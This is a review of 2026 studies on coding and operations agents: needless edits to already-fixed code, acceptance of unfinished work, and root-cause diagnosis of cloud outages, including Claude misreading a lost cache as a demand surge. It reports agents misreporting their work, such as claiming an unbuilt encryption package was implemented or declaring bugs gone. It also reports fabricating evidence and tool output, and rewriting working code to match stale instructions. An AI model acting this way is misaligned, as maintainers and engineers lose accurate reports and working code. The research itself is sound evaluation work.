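Outdated text can also lead coding agents to break working code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a related experiment in which agents were given an instruction file that no longer matched the project. Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those 20 the project's original tests then failed. Claude Code never rewrote working code to match the file, and adding one sentence to the instructions stopped Codex CLI from doing so.

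### Does more thinking or more evidence help?

Gloaguen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini the bare report at four settings for how much the model reasons before acting. It correctly abstained 61.5%, 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8% of the time, from the lowest setting to the highest. They report no significant effect.

The statistical test could hardly have found a significant effect of reasoning level. It considers only the order of the four results, and four are too few to reach the usual threshold of significance, even though these are in perfect order. The size of the effect is more informative. GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.5% in the main experiment, also at the highest level of reasoning. The gap between its two scores at that level was larger than the gap between the lowest and highest levels. If extra reasoning helps, it adds far less than the 28 points that the model gained from the abstain-or-fix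 instruction.

Better evidence made more difference. When the project already contained a test for the fixed bug, Sonnet 4.6 correctly abstained in 72.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 70.0%. When the researchers deleted the project's history and left the agent to install the software it needed to run tests, the rates fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. Under these same conditions, the abstain-or-fix instruction raised them to 72.9% and 85.0%. Evidently, the agents could check for the bug without the history or a prepared environment, but they often didn't when given only the bug report.

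### Code that is only partly fixed

In real projects, someone may have tried to fix a bug and failed. An agent that has learned to leave fixed code alone should still repair code that is still broken after such an attempt. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this on 150 tasks for which GPT-5 nano, a weak model, had produced an incorrect patch. They applied the patch and gave the agent the original bug report.

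| Model and instruction | Left fixed code alone (correct) | Left broken code alone (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, issue | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, issue | 60.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix | 88.5% | 93.6% |

Both models abstained at least as often on the broken code as on the fixed code, whichever instruction they had. An agent that could tell the two apart would abstain often on the fixed code and rarely on the broken code.

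Suppose a team has 100 old bug reports with attempted fixes, and half of the fixes worked. At these rates, Sonnet 4.6 with the abstain-or-fix instruction would leave the code alone for about 40 of the 50 bugs that are gone and about 41 of the 50 that remain. The team would learn almost nothing from the model's decision to abstain, because the chance that the bug was gone would still be about one in two.

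The instruction also reduced needed edits about as much as unneeded ones, so the models abstained more often without getting much better at judging when to abstain. It removed 71% of GPT-5.4 mini's edits to fixed code and 72% of its edits to broken code. For Sonnet 4.6, it removed 44% and 36%.

This holds only for partly fixed code. With the same instruction, Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 80.5% of the fixed bugs. It solved 72.5% of the untouched ones, so it abstained on at most 27.5% of those. It could therefore tell an untouched bug from a fixed one fairly well. A likely reason partial fixes are harder is that the agent tries to reproduce the bug by running the example in the report. A bad patch may handle that example but fail on others, and then the check finds no bug.

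The comparison between the two columns is weak because they cover different tasks. The 150 partly fixed tasks are ones that GPT-5 nano had failed, and they are much harder. Even starting from the original code, Sonnet 4.6 solved only 27.3% of them, compared with 72.0% of the full set of 200. An agent that can't work out the right fix may also be unable to see what is wrong with a bad one. To separate the difficulty of the tasks from the effect of the bad patches, the researchers would have needed to apply the correct fix to the same 150 tasks and count how often the agents abstained.

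Solve rates on the same tasks fell sharply. With the bad patch in place and only the bare report, Sonnet 4.6 solved 8.7% instead of 27.3%, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 5.3% instead of 24.4%. The abstain-or-fix instruction lowered these rates further, to 6.0% and 2.9%, but these additional drops are within the margin of error. Most of the edits the instruction prevented wouldn't have fixed the bug anyway. Its main drawback is that the agent reports a bug as gone when it isn't, and a maintainer who believes this will close the report.

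Action bias alone doesn't explain these results, because the agents usually left the partly fixed code unedited. Perhaps they are quick to trust any sign that somebody has already dealt with the problem, whether or not the repair worked.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found much the same with newer models and a better control. They collected 198 cases in which one agent declared its work complete although hidden tests still failed. They then gave a second agent the original request and the unfinished work, with no hint that anything was wrong. The second agent also tried each task from a clean start, so task difficulty can't explain the difference.

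All five models did worse when they inherited the unfinished work. On the coding tasks, GPT-6 Sol fell from 65.6% to 33.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 72.2% to 20.0%. The inherited code was often nearly right, passing 98.4% of the hidden tests in the median case. In 59 to 88% of the failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, because the agents used the earlier work to decide what was left to do and didn't check it against the request.

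In one case, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the inherited changes, ran the project's own tests, found that they all passed, and submitted without changing any files. It reported that it had implemented the encryption package the user had asked for. Eleven hidden tests still failed, although the same model had passed all eleven from a clean start. Most requests in SWE-Residual are larger jobs than a typical bug fix, so the percentages may not apply to bug reports.

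### The already-fixed test in *Confident and Wrong*

Mehta (2026, *Confident and Wrong*) ran a smaller test of the same kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Mehta first applied the correct fix to ten SWE-bench Verified tasks, then ran each model five times on each task. The models submitted a change in 60 to 90% of runs. GPT-5 did best, submitting an empty patch in 40% of its runs.

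These rates look worse than those in FixedBench, but part of the gap may come from the scoring. Mehta counted any non-empty patch as a false action, while Gloaguen and colleagues ignored new tests and comments. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 added a test in 69% of the runs where it correctly abstained. If those tests had counted against it, its score would have dropped from 65% to about 20%, which is within the range Mehta found. Ten tasks is also a very small sample, and five runs on the same task tend to give similar results.

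In the main part of Mehta's study, each model tried 50 tasks involving real bugs, five times each. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of its runs and solved the task in 44% of them. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches were wrong. Mehta calls this silent semantic failure, because such a run looks normal until somebody runs the tests.

The wrong patches for a given task also resembled one another far more than patches for different tasks did, which suggests that the model misread the bug in the same way each time. In one task, the astronomy library Astropy was silently converting a certain kind of data when a user added it to a table, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the conversion and added a warning. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. An engineer who reran the agent to check its diagnosis would have got the same wrong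 answer, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a diagnosis is right.

Mehta then tried telling the agent, before its first edit, either to state its understanding of the bug and its plan or to write and run a small test that failed because of the bug. Neither instruction raised the share of solved runs by much, if at all.

| Instruction before the first edit | Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved | GPT-5, solved |
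|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| State the bug and the plan | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Write a failing test | not run | 44.0% |

The second instruction reduced the number of tasks on which GPT-5 failed silently from 19 to 16. It helped on three of the five projects but hurt on scikit-learn and SymPy. According to Mehta, writing a test first on those two projects used up effort that the agent needed for a hard task.

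Mehta's conclusion that this whole class of instructions doesn't work is too broad. Mehta tested both instructions only on code that still had its bug, and neither offered the option of changing nothing. In FixedBench, the abstain-or-fix instruction also left solve rates on real bugs about the same and helped only on code that needed no repair, a benefit that an experiment like Mehta's couldn't have detected. In both studies, telling an agent to check before it edits did little for its ability to fix real bugs.

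### Newer models and other remedies

Newer models still make this mistake. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on repair tasks with various obstacles. In one set of runs, the reported bug wasn't there, and an agent passed only if it submitted an empty patch and reported the mismatch. In about 84% of these runs, agents ran the relevant code successfully before changing anything, but only 10.7% of runs passed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 102 of its runs, although it had run the code successfully first in about two-thirds of them.

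The pass rate is low partly because an agent that changes nothing still fails if it doesn't explain why. Chen and colleagues also gave the agents a tool for handing the problem over to a human, but the pass rate barely changed, to 11.5%. That may be because the instruction that came with the tool was about faults in the agent's working environment, such as files it couldn't write to, and not about missing bugs. The abstain-or-fix instruction describes the agent's exact situation.

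Some models are much better than others at deciding when to abstain, at least on an easier task. *DoGBench* (2026) tested whether agents could tell if a project's documentation needed an update. GPT-5.5 made 96.3% of the needed updates but abstained in only 28.6% of the cases that needed none. Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer of the needed updates, 79.3%, but abstained in 85.7% of the other cases. It therefore abstained about four times as often when no update was needed as when one was. The agents in the partial-fix test did not show this kind of difference.

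A developer can also leave the decision to a separate model. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google does this with an abstention policy.

Another approach is to give the agent a record of what it has already checked. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) studied agents that received a mistaken complaint from a simulated user about code they had written. Depending on the model, Gemini agents made unnecessary edits after 56 to 80% of these complaints. The range fell to 23 to 50% when the agents had to write down their main claims about the code, the evidence for each and their confidence before reading the complaint.

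Bui also tried telling an agent to stand firm unless it received new evidence, which had a similar drawback to the abstain-or-fix instruction. With stand-firm rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash left its code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports it received while its work was unfinished. With the written record, it attempted a fix for all 11 such reports. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent can resist false reports without ignoring true ones if it has evidence to compare them with. An agent that opens an unfamiliar project to deal with an old bug report has no such record, so it has to gather the evidence after reading that the code is broken.

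## Cloud outages where the fault is real and the stated cause is wrong

When a cloud service is down, something is broken, so a model that names a cause could be right. But it may describe the symptom correctly and make up the cause, or name the right component and give a false account of how it brought the service down.

### Diagnosis from a written report

*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The companies' engineers wrote the reports after the outages, and nearly all the reports gave the root cause. Annotators separated the cause from the description of the symptoms and deleted any sentence that revealed it. A model then had to state the cause from the report's title and a short summary, without logs or metrics.

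The researchers themselves read 375 of the answers, which GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave for 125 incidents. Only 99 answers (26.4%) were correct, and 7 of those matched the real cause precisely. In 16 cases the model declined to name a cause because it lacked evidence. The other 260 answers were wrong.

One of the wrong answers concerned an outage in July 2022, when Google's customers couldn't attach files to support cases for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. The model answered that file uploads had failed, probably because of a problem with the backend service, API or database that handled them. This repeats the summary and adds a list of common places for a fault, which doesn't include the load balancer. The model suggested identifying the root cause, fixing it and holding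 a post-mortem, whereas Google's engineers had switched off attachments and reversed the configuration change.

But the summary didn't mention a load balancer, and no engineer could have worked out the cause from it. The best answer was that the summary contained too little information. Tran and colleagues' scheme counts that answer as incorrect, just like a fabricated cause. Their 26.4% therefore partly measures how well models guess the usual cause of such an outage, and the 16 refusals may have been among the most sensible answers in the sample.

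### Why word-overlap scores reward a wrong answer

Reading answers takes a long time, so researchers often score them with a program. BLEU and ROUGE, which come from research on translation and summarisation, measure how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU-4 counts how many of the answer's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

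The sentences below are a simplified version of the file-upload case. Each has ten words.

- Reference: File uploads failed because of a load balancer configuration change.
- Wrong answer: File uploads failed because of a problem in the database.
- Right answer: A new load balancer setting stopped users from attaching files.

| Overlap with the reference | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
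| Single words | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Runs of two words | 5 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Runs of three words | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Runs of four words | 3 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Longest series in the same order | 6 words | 3 words |
| ROUGE-L | 0.60 | 0.30 |

BLEU-4 is the fourth root of the product of the first four fractions, so for the wrong answer it is (6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52. Because all three sentences have the same length, ROUGE-L is the length of the longest shared series divided by ten. The wrong answer scores much higher on both measures.

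Tran and colleagues explain that root cause descriptions often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B is the cause. The model can copy A from the summary. If it then makes up B, it has still reproduced much of the reference.

Real answers are longer and share far fewer words with the reference. On a scale of 0 to 100, the models' first choices averaged between 8 and 17 for ROUGE-L and never more than 3.1 for BLEU-4. Their average scores on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, differed little, all falling between 77 and 82. GPT-4.1 had the best BERTScore on the reports from three of the five cloud systems. When the researchers read the answers, they judged 34 of its 125 correct, compared with 33 and 32 for the other two models, and found factual errors in more of its wrong answers than in those of either other model.

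According to Tran and colleagues, earlier studies of incident reports, including the first to train models on Microsoft's private reports, relied on the same kinds of scores. A good result in those studies is weak evidence that the models found the causes.

### Invented evidence and invented links

Riddell and colleagues tested how well models reason about telemetry, using 300 cases from two demonstration applications with injected faults. They reduced the telemetry to a list of alerts, such as one for each time a metric moved more than three standard deviations from its average. They also mapped which services call one another and which machines host them.

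Six open models, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, worked on the cases in up to three ways. They received all the information at once and answered immediately, looked up alerts and parts of the map one step at a time, or wrote a plan and then carried it out. There were 48,000 runs in total.

The most accurate model was Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters. Its first choice had both the right component and the right fault type in at most 31% of cases on the simpler application and 3.5% on the larger one. Random guessing would have scored 2% and 0.1%.

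Letting the models investigate made their explanations look more plausible without making their diagnoses much more accurate. On the simpler application, when Llama 3.3 answered immediately, its first choice came with a possible path for the fault in 45% of cases, and its diagnosis was right in 25%. Those figures were 62% and 27% when it looked things up step by step, and 72% and 23% when it planned first. A path counted as possible if it existed on the map, whether or not the fault had spread that way.

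To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5 label 3,073 of the transcripts using a list of 16 reasoning failures. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 30 transcripts and found the labels reliable. Five of the failures amount to inventing evidence or a causal link. The examples in the table are adapted from the instructions given to GPT-5.

| Failure | What the model does | Example |
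|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or log entry that isn't in the data | It reports that a database's disk activity rose, but there is no such alert. |
| Simulated tool output | Makes up the result of a tool call and treats it as real | It assumes that a log shows a refused connection, then cites the log as evidence. |
| Spurious causal attribution | Claims a link that neither the alerts nor the map supports | It blames a slow shipping service on the disk of a machine that doesn't host it. |
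| Temporal misordering | Names a cause that came after its effect | It blames problems that began at 12:15 on a data save that started at 12:20. |
| Confused provenance | Blames the component that reported the error | A web service logs an error in another service, and the model blames the web service. |

*LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the University of Waterloo researchers' summary of their study, reports that the two most common failures were fabricated evidence and evidence too weak to support the claim.

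The instructions encouraged both failures. Each case had one fault, but the model had to give three possible causes, each with a justification and a path, so at least two had to be wrong. GPT-5 recorded a failure if it appeared in any of the three. Riddell and colleagues noticed that models often strained to find a second or third cause in cases where GPT-5 had flagged weak evidence or confused provenance. The counts therefore don't show how often the models would have fabricated evidence if they had been allowed to give one cause or none.

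Some fabrication occurred because a model had not explored the map. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 used its tools to do so in only 23% of its step-by-step runs, compared with about 95% for the other models. On the simpler application, its first choice of cause then had a possible path just 1% of the time.

More data didn't always help. Without the alerts based on request traces, the models usually gave possible paths more often, by as much as 28 percentage points. With those alerts, they tended to focus on which service had called which and overlook other connections, such as two services sharing a machine.

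### The right component with the wrong explanation

Stronger models find the faulty component much more often, but their explanations remain incomplete. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 500 failures in TrainTicket, a demonstration ticket-booking system. They traced how the fault had spread in each failure, and people checked the resulting path. They tested nine agent designs with Qwen3.5-Plus and one of them, ThinkDepth.ai, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 too, which produced 5,000 transcripts.

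With Qwen3.5-Plus, the agents named the right component in 43 to 80% of cases, depending on their design. ThinkDepth.ai's rate rose from 79.2% to 90.0% when Sonnet 4.6 replaced Qwen3.5-Plus.

The researchers also scored the agents' accounts of how the fault had spread. Suppose a fault in a database slows the order service, which delays payments, which makes the website time out. That is four components with three links between them. An agent reports that the database slowed the order service and that the order service made the website time out, and leaves out payments. It has named three of the four components but found only one of the three links, and one of the two links it reported is wrong. The two scores are

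components: 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) ≈ 0.86

links: 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.40

Each formula divides twice the number of correct items by the sum of the number the agent reported and the number there really were. This agent would get full marks on a test that required only the root cause.

Even in the runs that named the right component, the average score for links was never above 0.67, and for the weakest design it was 0.15. The better model found the faulty component more often but was no better at explaining how the fault spread. In the same agent, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.67 for links and Qwen3.5-Plus scored 0.66.

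These averages don't show how many explanations were wrong, because an agent loses points both for leaving out a link and for making one up. Lu and colleagues cite a more direct figure from OpenRCA 2.0, a related benchmark by several of the same researchers. There, 76.0% of agents identified a correct component, but only 61.5% followed a verified path from it to the symptom. If both percentages refer to the same runs, about one correct answer in five lacked a verified path.

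An incorrect stated cause matters less if the engineer only needs to repair the database than if they rely on the explanation to check the diagnosis or decide which other services need attention.

### Three families of failure

Two of the researchers read all 154 transcripts in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong component, 50 with Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen3.5-Plus. They sorted the mistakes into three families by whether the agent never gathered the decisive evidence, misread it, or ignored it in its reasoning. A single run could contain several mistakes. The table shows examples from each family.

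| Family | Mistake | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not gathered | Claimed that one service affected another without checking the requests between them | 54% | 68% |
| Evidence not gathered | Made no comparison with a healthy period | 26% | 52% |
| Evidence misread | Confused the service making a request with the one receiving it | 86% | 62% |
| Evidence misread | Blamed the component with the most conspicuous symptoms | 42% | 33% |
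| Evidence misread | Took silence as a sign of health | 30% | 44% |
| Ungrounded reasoning | Made up a kind of fault that wasn't on the list of permitted answers | 82% | 20% |
| Ungrounded reasoning | Kept an early theory despite contrary evidence | 28% | 35% |

A lack of logged errors is misleading because a crashed service may stop writing them. Conspicuous symptoms also mislead, because the component reporting the most errors is often affected by a fault elsewhere. Claude was similarly misled at Anthropic when it diagnosed a lost cache as a capacity shortage.

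Sonnet 4.6 failed half as often as Qwen3.5-Plus, but it made up a kind of fault in about 41 of its 500 runs, compared with about 21 for Qwen3.5-Plus. The researchers suggest that Sonnet 4.6 is better at forming new theories from the evidence but sometimes goes too far, while Qwen3.5-Plus tends to stay with the most obvious signals. Some of the 41 answers may have broken the test's rules without being inventions, because an answer outside the permitted list could still reasonably describe the fault. The researchers didn't check for this mistake in runs that named the right component.

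Long investigations were associated with failure, as they were for the healthy networks in FaulT-Bench. In nearly all the designs for which the researchers counted steps, failed runs took longer than successful ones, by up to 11 rounds of queries.

### Turning the failures into checks

Lu and colleagues used this list of mistakes to design DiagGuard, a set of checks that they added to existing agents. It has two parts, neither of which has access to the correct diagnosis. The Grounder gives the agent a profile of the available telemetry before its first query, showing which kinds of evidence it could consult. The Verifier makes the agent audit itself before it starts investigating and, once it has drafted a diagnosis, reconcile the draft with the evidence it has collected.

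In one test, a disk fault on a storage machine was visible only as slow responses in the services that depended on it. Without DiagGuard, the agent focused on a constantly noisy advertising service and never checked the storage machines. With DiagGuard, it went on to check them and found the faulty one.

DiagGuard raised accuracy in all fourteen combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The smallest and largest gains both come from a set of only 57 incidents. The smallest amounts to two more incidents solved, and the largest was for an agent that had solved only two without DiagGuard. In a larger and more reliable experiment, ThinkDepth.ai, using the model Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, attempted 400 other incidents five times in each of four setups.

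| Setup | Right component | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|
| No DiagGuard | 43.5% | $0.09 |
| Grounder only | 48.0% | $0.10 |
| Verifier only | 47.6% | $0.17 |
| Both | 52.5% | $0.16 |

The standard deviation across the five attempts was 1.6 points or less in every setup, so the nine-point gain from using both parts is very unlikely to be due to chance. The Grounder provides about half of that gain and uses almost no extra resources.

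With DiagGuard, agents working on the 57 incidents claimed an unchecked link between services in 45% of runs, down from 57%, and gave up on a source of evidence after an error in 5%, down from 15%. But they confused the two sides of a request about as often as before (13.6%, compared with 11.8%). DiagGuard seems to make agents gather more evidence without making them much better at interpreting it. Even with both parts in use, ThinkDepth.ai still blamed the wrong component in almost half of the 400 incidents.

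### Correct diagnoses without the decisive evidence

An agent can also reach the right answer without showing that it is right. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They injected 754 faults into two demonstration applications on a real Kubernetes cluster and confirmed that each had taken effect. They recorded the output of twelve diagnostic tools so that every agent could investigate the same outage. For each case, they listed the facts an investigator would have to establish and allowed for different ways of establishing them.

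GPT-5 named both the right component and the right type of fault in 68% of cases on each application. It made nearly half of these correct diagnoses without collecting all the evidence needed (33.1% of all cases on one application and 29.4% on the other).

In one case, a login service couldn't reach its database. An agent saw that the service's connection to port 34001 was refused, and it reported that the port number was wrong. The agent was right, because the database used port 3306. But it never looked up the database's port, and the connection could also have been refused because the database had crashed.

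In another case, a product catalogue's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds, with no errors in the logs. An agent reported that the code contained an artificial delay. The code did contain an instruction to wait three seconds, but the agent hadn't opened the source code, although it had a tool for doing so.

The test made such a specific guess easier, because every agent received a list of the permitted components and fault types that included an artificial delay in the code. Nobody has such a list in a real outage, so an agent that skipped the same check there would probably be wrong more often.

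The researchers checked their list of required facts for mistakes by auditing 100 diagnoses, from three models, that were correct but had incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log entry or event without tracing it to the faulty setting or component. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted several causes. In the other 5, it had proved the cause in a valid way that the researchers had overlooked.

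In these diagnoses, the stated fault occurred and produced the symptom, so the cause wasn't invented. But the same habits will produce an invented cause whenever the revealing log entry is misleading or missing. GPT-5's results on the larger application fit this. It solved 88% of the cases rated easy and 89% of the medium ones, but none of the hard ones, which were slowdowns that left no explicit clue. No other model solved more than 29% of the hard cases.

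Collecting the right evidence doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. In about a fifth of cases, Qwen3-14B, a small model, established every required fact and still gave a wrong answer. Agents can also produce misleading evidence. Wang and colleagues describe how an agent can test a connection on the wrong port, be refused, and mistake the refusal for a symptom of the outage.

### The case for simpler agents

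Some of these failures may come from how people build diagnostic agents. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a capable model does better if it can decide for itself what to look at. They tested this on 90 outages from eight public datasets.

The researchers used three simple harnesses. In the first, the model receives a package of evidence and answers in a single call. In the second, the model writes its own database queries. The third is Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, in which the model writes its own analysis programs. The researchers compared these with five published diagnostic agents, whose designers had fixed parts of the investigation in advance, and with seven methods that use statistics or causal analysis instead of a language model.

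| Method | Right component named first |
|---|---|
| Codex | 77% |
| Model writes database queries | 73% |
| Single call | 65% |
| Five published diagnostic agents | 16–53% |
| Seven methods without a language model | 6–39% |
| Random choice | 5.5% |

The figures for the language-model methods are averages over two or three mid-priced models from 2026: GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. A stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, reached 87% in Codex. At a higher reasoning setting it reached 88.9%, and each outage cost about 26 cents and took under five minutes.

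One outage shows how a fixed procedure can go wrong. A configuration fault had cut off traffic to an online shop's inventory service. The shopping-cart service logged 609 refused connections to it, up from 43 before the fault. The inventory service logged no errors, because it was no longer receiving requests.

With GPT-6 Luna as the model, all three simple harnesses correctly identified the inventory service as the cause. A published agent called FoA chose a built-in procedure that had no step for reading logs, and it named the shopping cart instead. Another agent, mABC, traced the failing requests from service to service and also stopped at the shopping cart, because the inventory service had no requests to examine. Lu and colleagues list treating a lack of data as a sign of health among the models' mistakes, but here the program around the model caused the error.

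Other results also show simple, general-purpose agents doing better. In Lu and colleagues' study, the four general-purpose agents scored 65 to 80% and the five specialised ones scored 43 to 53%, although all nine used the same model. In Cloud-OpsBench, moving the model GLM-5.1 from a basic step-by-step agent to Codex raised the share of correct diagnoses from 81% to 86% on one application and from 55% to 67% on the other. The share of investigations with complete evidence rose even more, from 68% to 83% on the first application and from 38% to 81% on the second.

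It is less certain that the fixed procedures are to blame. Bi and colleagues measured the share of each agent's model calls that its program had fixed in advance. The share was zero for the simple harnesses and between 10% and 100% for the published agents. But published agents with a higher share weren't consistently less accurate. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet removed the fixed steps from one of these agents to see whether it improves.

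Procedures can also help. SADE's playbooks made it much better than Claude Code at naming faults on the NIKA networks, and DiagGuard improved even ThinkDepth.ai, a general-purpose agent. DiagGuard reminds the agent what to check but lets it choose its own queries, which is close to Bi and colleagues' recommendation to offer the model procedures as optional guidance.

A stronger model also gives more consistent answers. The researchers ran the simple harnesses three times with GPT-6 Luna, and in about a third of the outages the answer was right in some attempts and wrong in others. For the two agents they also ran three times with GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in 7 to 8% of outages. Repeating a diagnosis can therefore expose some guesses, but fewer when the model is stronger.

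### Healthy systems are still untested

Bi and colleagues scored the components each method named and their order, but not the method's explanation. An agent that correctly blamed the inventory service but wrongly claimed it had run out of memory would have received full marks. The 77% for Codex is therefore an upper limit on how often it named the right component for the right reason.

Their test also can't show whether a free-ranging agent would leave a healthy system alone, because in every outage the agent received a period marked as abnormal and a request for a ranked list of culprits. They excluded 56 candidate outages because neither an automatic check nor a language model could find any evidence of the fault in the telemetry. That makes sense for comparing how well agents find faults, but it removed the cases in which a good agent should have answered that the telemetry doesn't reveal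 a cause.

The other four studies have the same gap, since every one of their cases contains a real fault. An agent that can look anywhere can keep looking until it finds something odd, as Claude Code often did in FaulT-Bench when the complaint was vague. Nobody knows whether Codex or the query-writing agent would do the same in a cloud application. Researchers could test this by adding fault-free profiles to the outages and allowing "no fault found" as an answer.

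## Anthropic's outages: a lost cache diagnosed as a capacity shortage

Palcuie works on keeping Claude running, and since about January 2026 he has tended to ask Claude about an outage before opening his monitoring dashboards. In an interview for QCon London (2026), where he spoke on 17 March, he said that Claude sometimes finds a problem faster than an engineer can and sometimes resembles "an overconfident junior". His main example of this overconfidence is a common outage at Anthropic in which the servers lose their key-value cache, which holds saved work. Claude kept attributing the outage to a rise in demand and recommending more servers.

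### What the cache saves

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. For each token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines how relevant the token is to later text, and the value carries the information it contributes. Neither changes when more text follows, so the servers can keep both in memory.

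Suppose a user sends a prompt of 10,000 tokens and gets an answer of 500. Without a cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for each new token:

10,000 + 10,001 + … + 10,499 = 5,124,750 tokens

With a cache, it processes the prompt once and then each new token once, except the last:

10,000 + 499 = 10,499 tokens

*Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) describes prefill, the processing of the prompt, as the expensive part of handling input. The cache also helps with the next request. In a long conversation, each new message is sent with all the previous ones, and Claude can reuse the saved keys and values for everything up to the first difference from the previous request.

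According to Palcuie, the cache can take up gigabytes and breaks easily. When it is lost, the servers have to repeat the prefill for many prompts at once, and nobody has set aside the computing power for that. *LUMEN* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures in model-serving systems, reports that when a machine fails, the interrupted requests have to repeat prefill from the beginning. If a quarter of the machines fail, each of the others also takes on a third more load. A real loss of capacity can therefore accompany a lost cache.

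### Why the graph looks like a surge in demand

If users send 1,000 requests a minute, each containing 20,000 tokens, and the cache covers 18,000 of each request's tokens, the servers have to process 2 million prompt tokens a minute. If the cache is lost, they have to process 20 million, even though the users are sending the same requests.

Palcuie showed a graph of such an outage. Requests roughly doubled when errors appeared, and later both fell together. Whenever he asked Claude what had happened, it answered that request volume had increased and that Anthropic needed more servers.

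Two chains of causes could produce this graph:

- Surge in demand: users send more requests → more prefill → overloaded servers → errors
- Lost cache: the cache is lost → old prompts go through prefill again → overloaded servers → errors

Palcuie doesn't explain why the number of requests doubled, and not just the work per request. The transcript labels the line "filter requests", which may be a mishearing of "prefill requests". If so, the line could include prompts that the servers were processing again. Retries could also explain the increase, because programs often resend failed requests. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 outages in which an overload sustained itself after its trigger had gone, and retries sustained more than half of them.

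Huang and colleagues distinguish organic load, which comes from a system's users, from system load, which also includes the extra work that a failure creates. The ratio of the two measures how much the failure has amplified the load:

amplification = system load / organic load

If users send 1,000 requests a minute and retries raise the total to 2,000, the amplification is 2. If users send all 2,000 themselves, it is 1. A graph of total requests looks the same in both cases.

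### Observations that separate the two explanations

The most direct check is the cache hit rate, the share of prompt tokens that the servers read from the cache. It should drop sharply when the cache is lost but stay about the same when more people use the service in the usual way.

| Measurement | Surge in demand | Lost cache |
|---|---|---|
| New requests from users, without retries | Rise | Stay about the same |
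| Cache hit rate | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Tokens newly processed per request | Stay about the same | Rise |

A big enough surge could also lower the hit rate, because new conversations would push older ones out of the limited memory. An engineer would then need to check whether user requests rose before the hit rate fell.

These measurements are easy to obtain. The manual for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, lists counters for cache hits and for tokens computed during prefill in *Production Metrics*. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), the Claude Code team runs alerts on its cache hit rate and declares an incident when the rate falls too low.

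Adding servers, as Claude advised, wouldn't test the diagnosis. Extra capacity can relieve an overload whatever its cause, so the errors might stop and make the wrong explanation look right. In April 2021, a software bug degraded a cache in Azure's domain name service, and retries added to the load. According to Huang and colleagues, engineers shed some of the load, fixed the trigger and then added capacity. Someone who knew only about the added capacity could easily have concluded that Azure had been short of servers.

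A failure at LiteLLM, whose software passes requests from other programs to model providers, shows the effects of a broken cache when demand is constant. *Incident Report* (Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes an update that disrupted caching for customers who used Claude Code through Amazon's cloud. Hit rates in active sessions fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and daily spending doubled or tripled for the same usage. The answers were still correct, and nothing in LiteLLM's tests or monitoring measured cache reads. A manager who saw only the bill would probably have assumed that the team was using Claude more.

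In spring 2026, some Anthropic customers reported reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning from the conversation, which also caused cache misses.

### Why Palcuie doubts that a written correction is enough

Palcuie has corrected Claude about the graph six or seven times. Engineers can put the correction in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, and he accepts that Claude then understands this particular outage. But he expects it to keep confusing correlation with causation in "the other 99 situations". The 99 is a figure of speech, since he reports no count of right and wrong diagnoses.

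His argument is plausible because a note about the cache covers only one pair of measurements. Claude also needs to ask whether a third event could have raised both whenever two measurements rise together. A narrow note could even cause the opposite mistake, with Claude blaming the cache during a real surge in demand.

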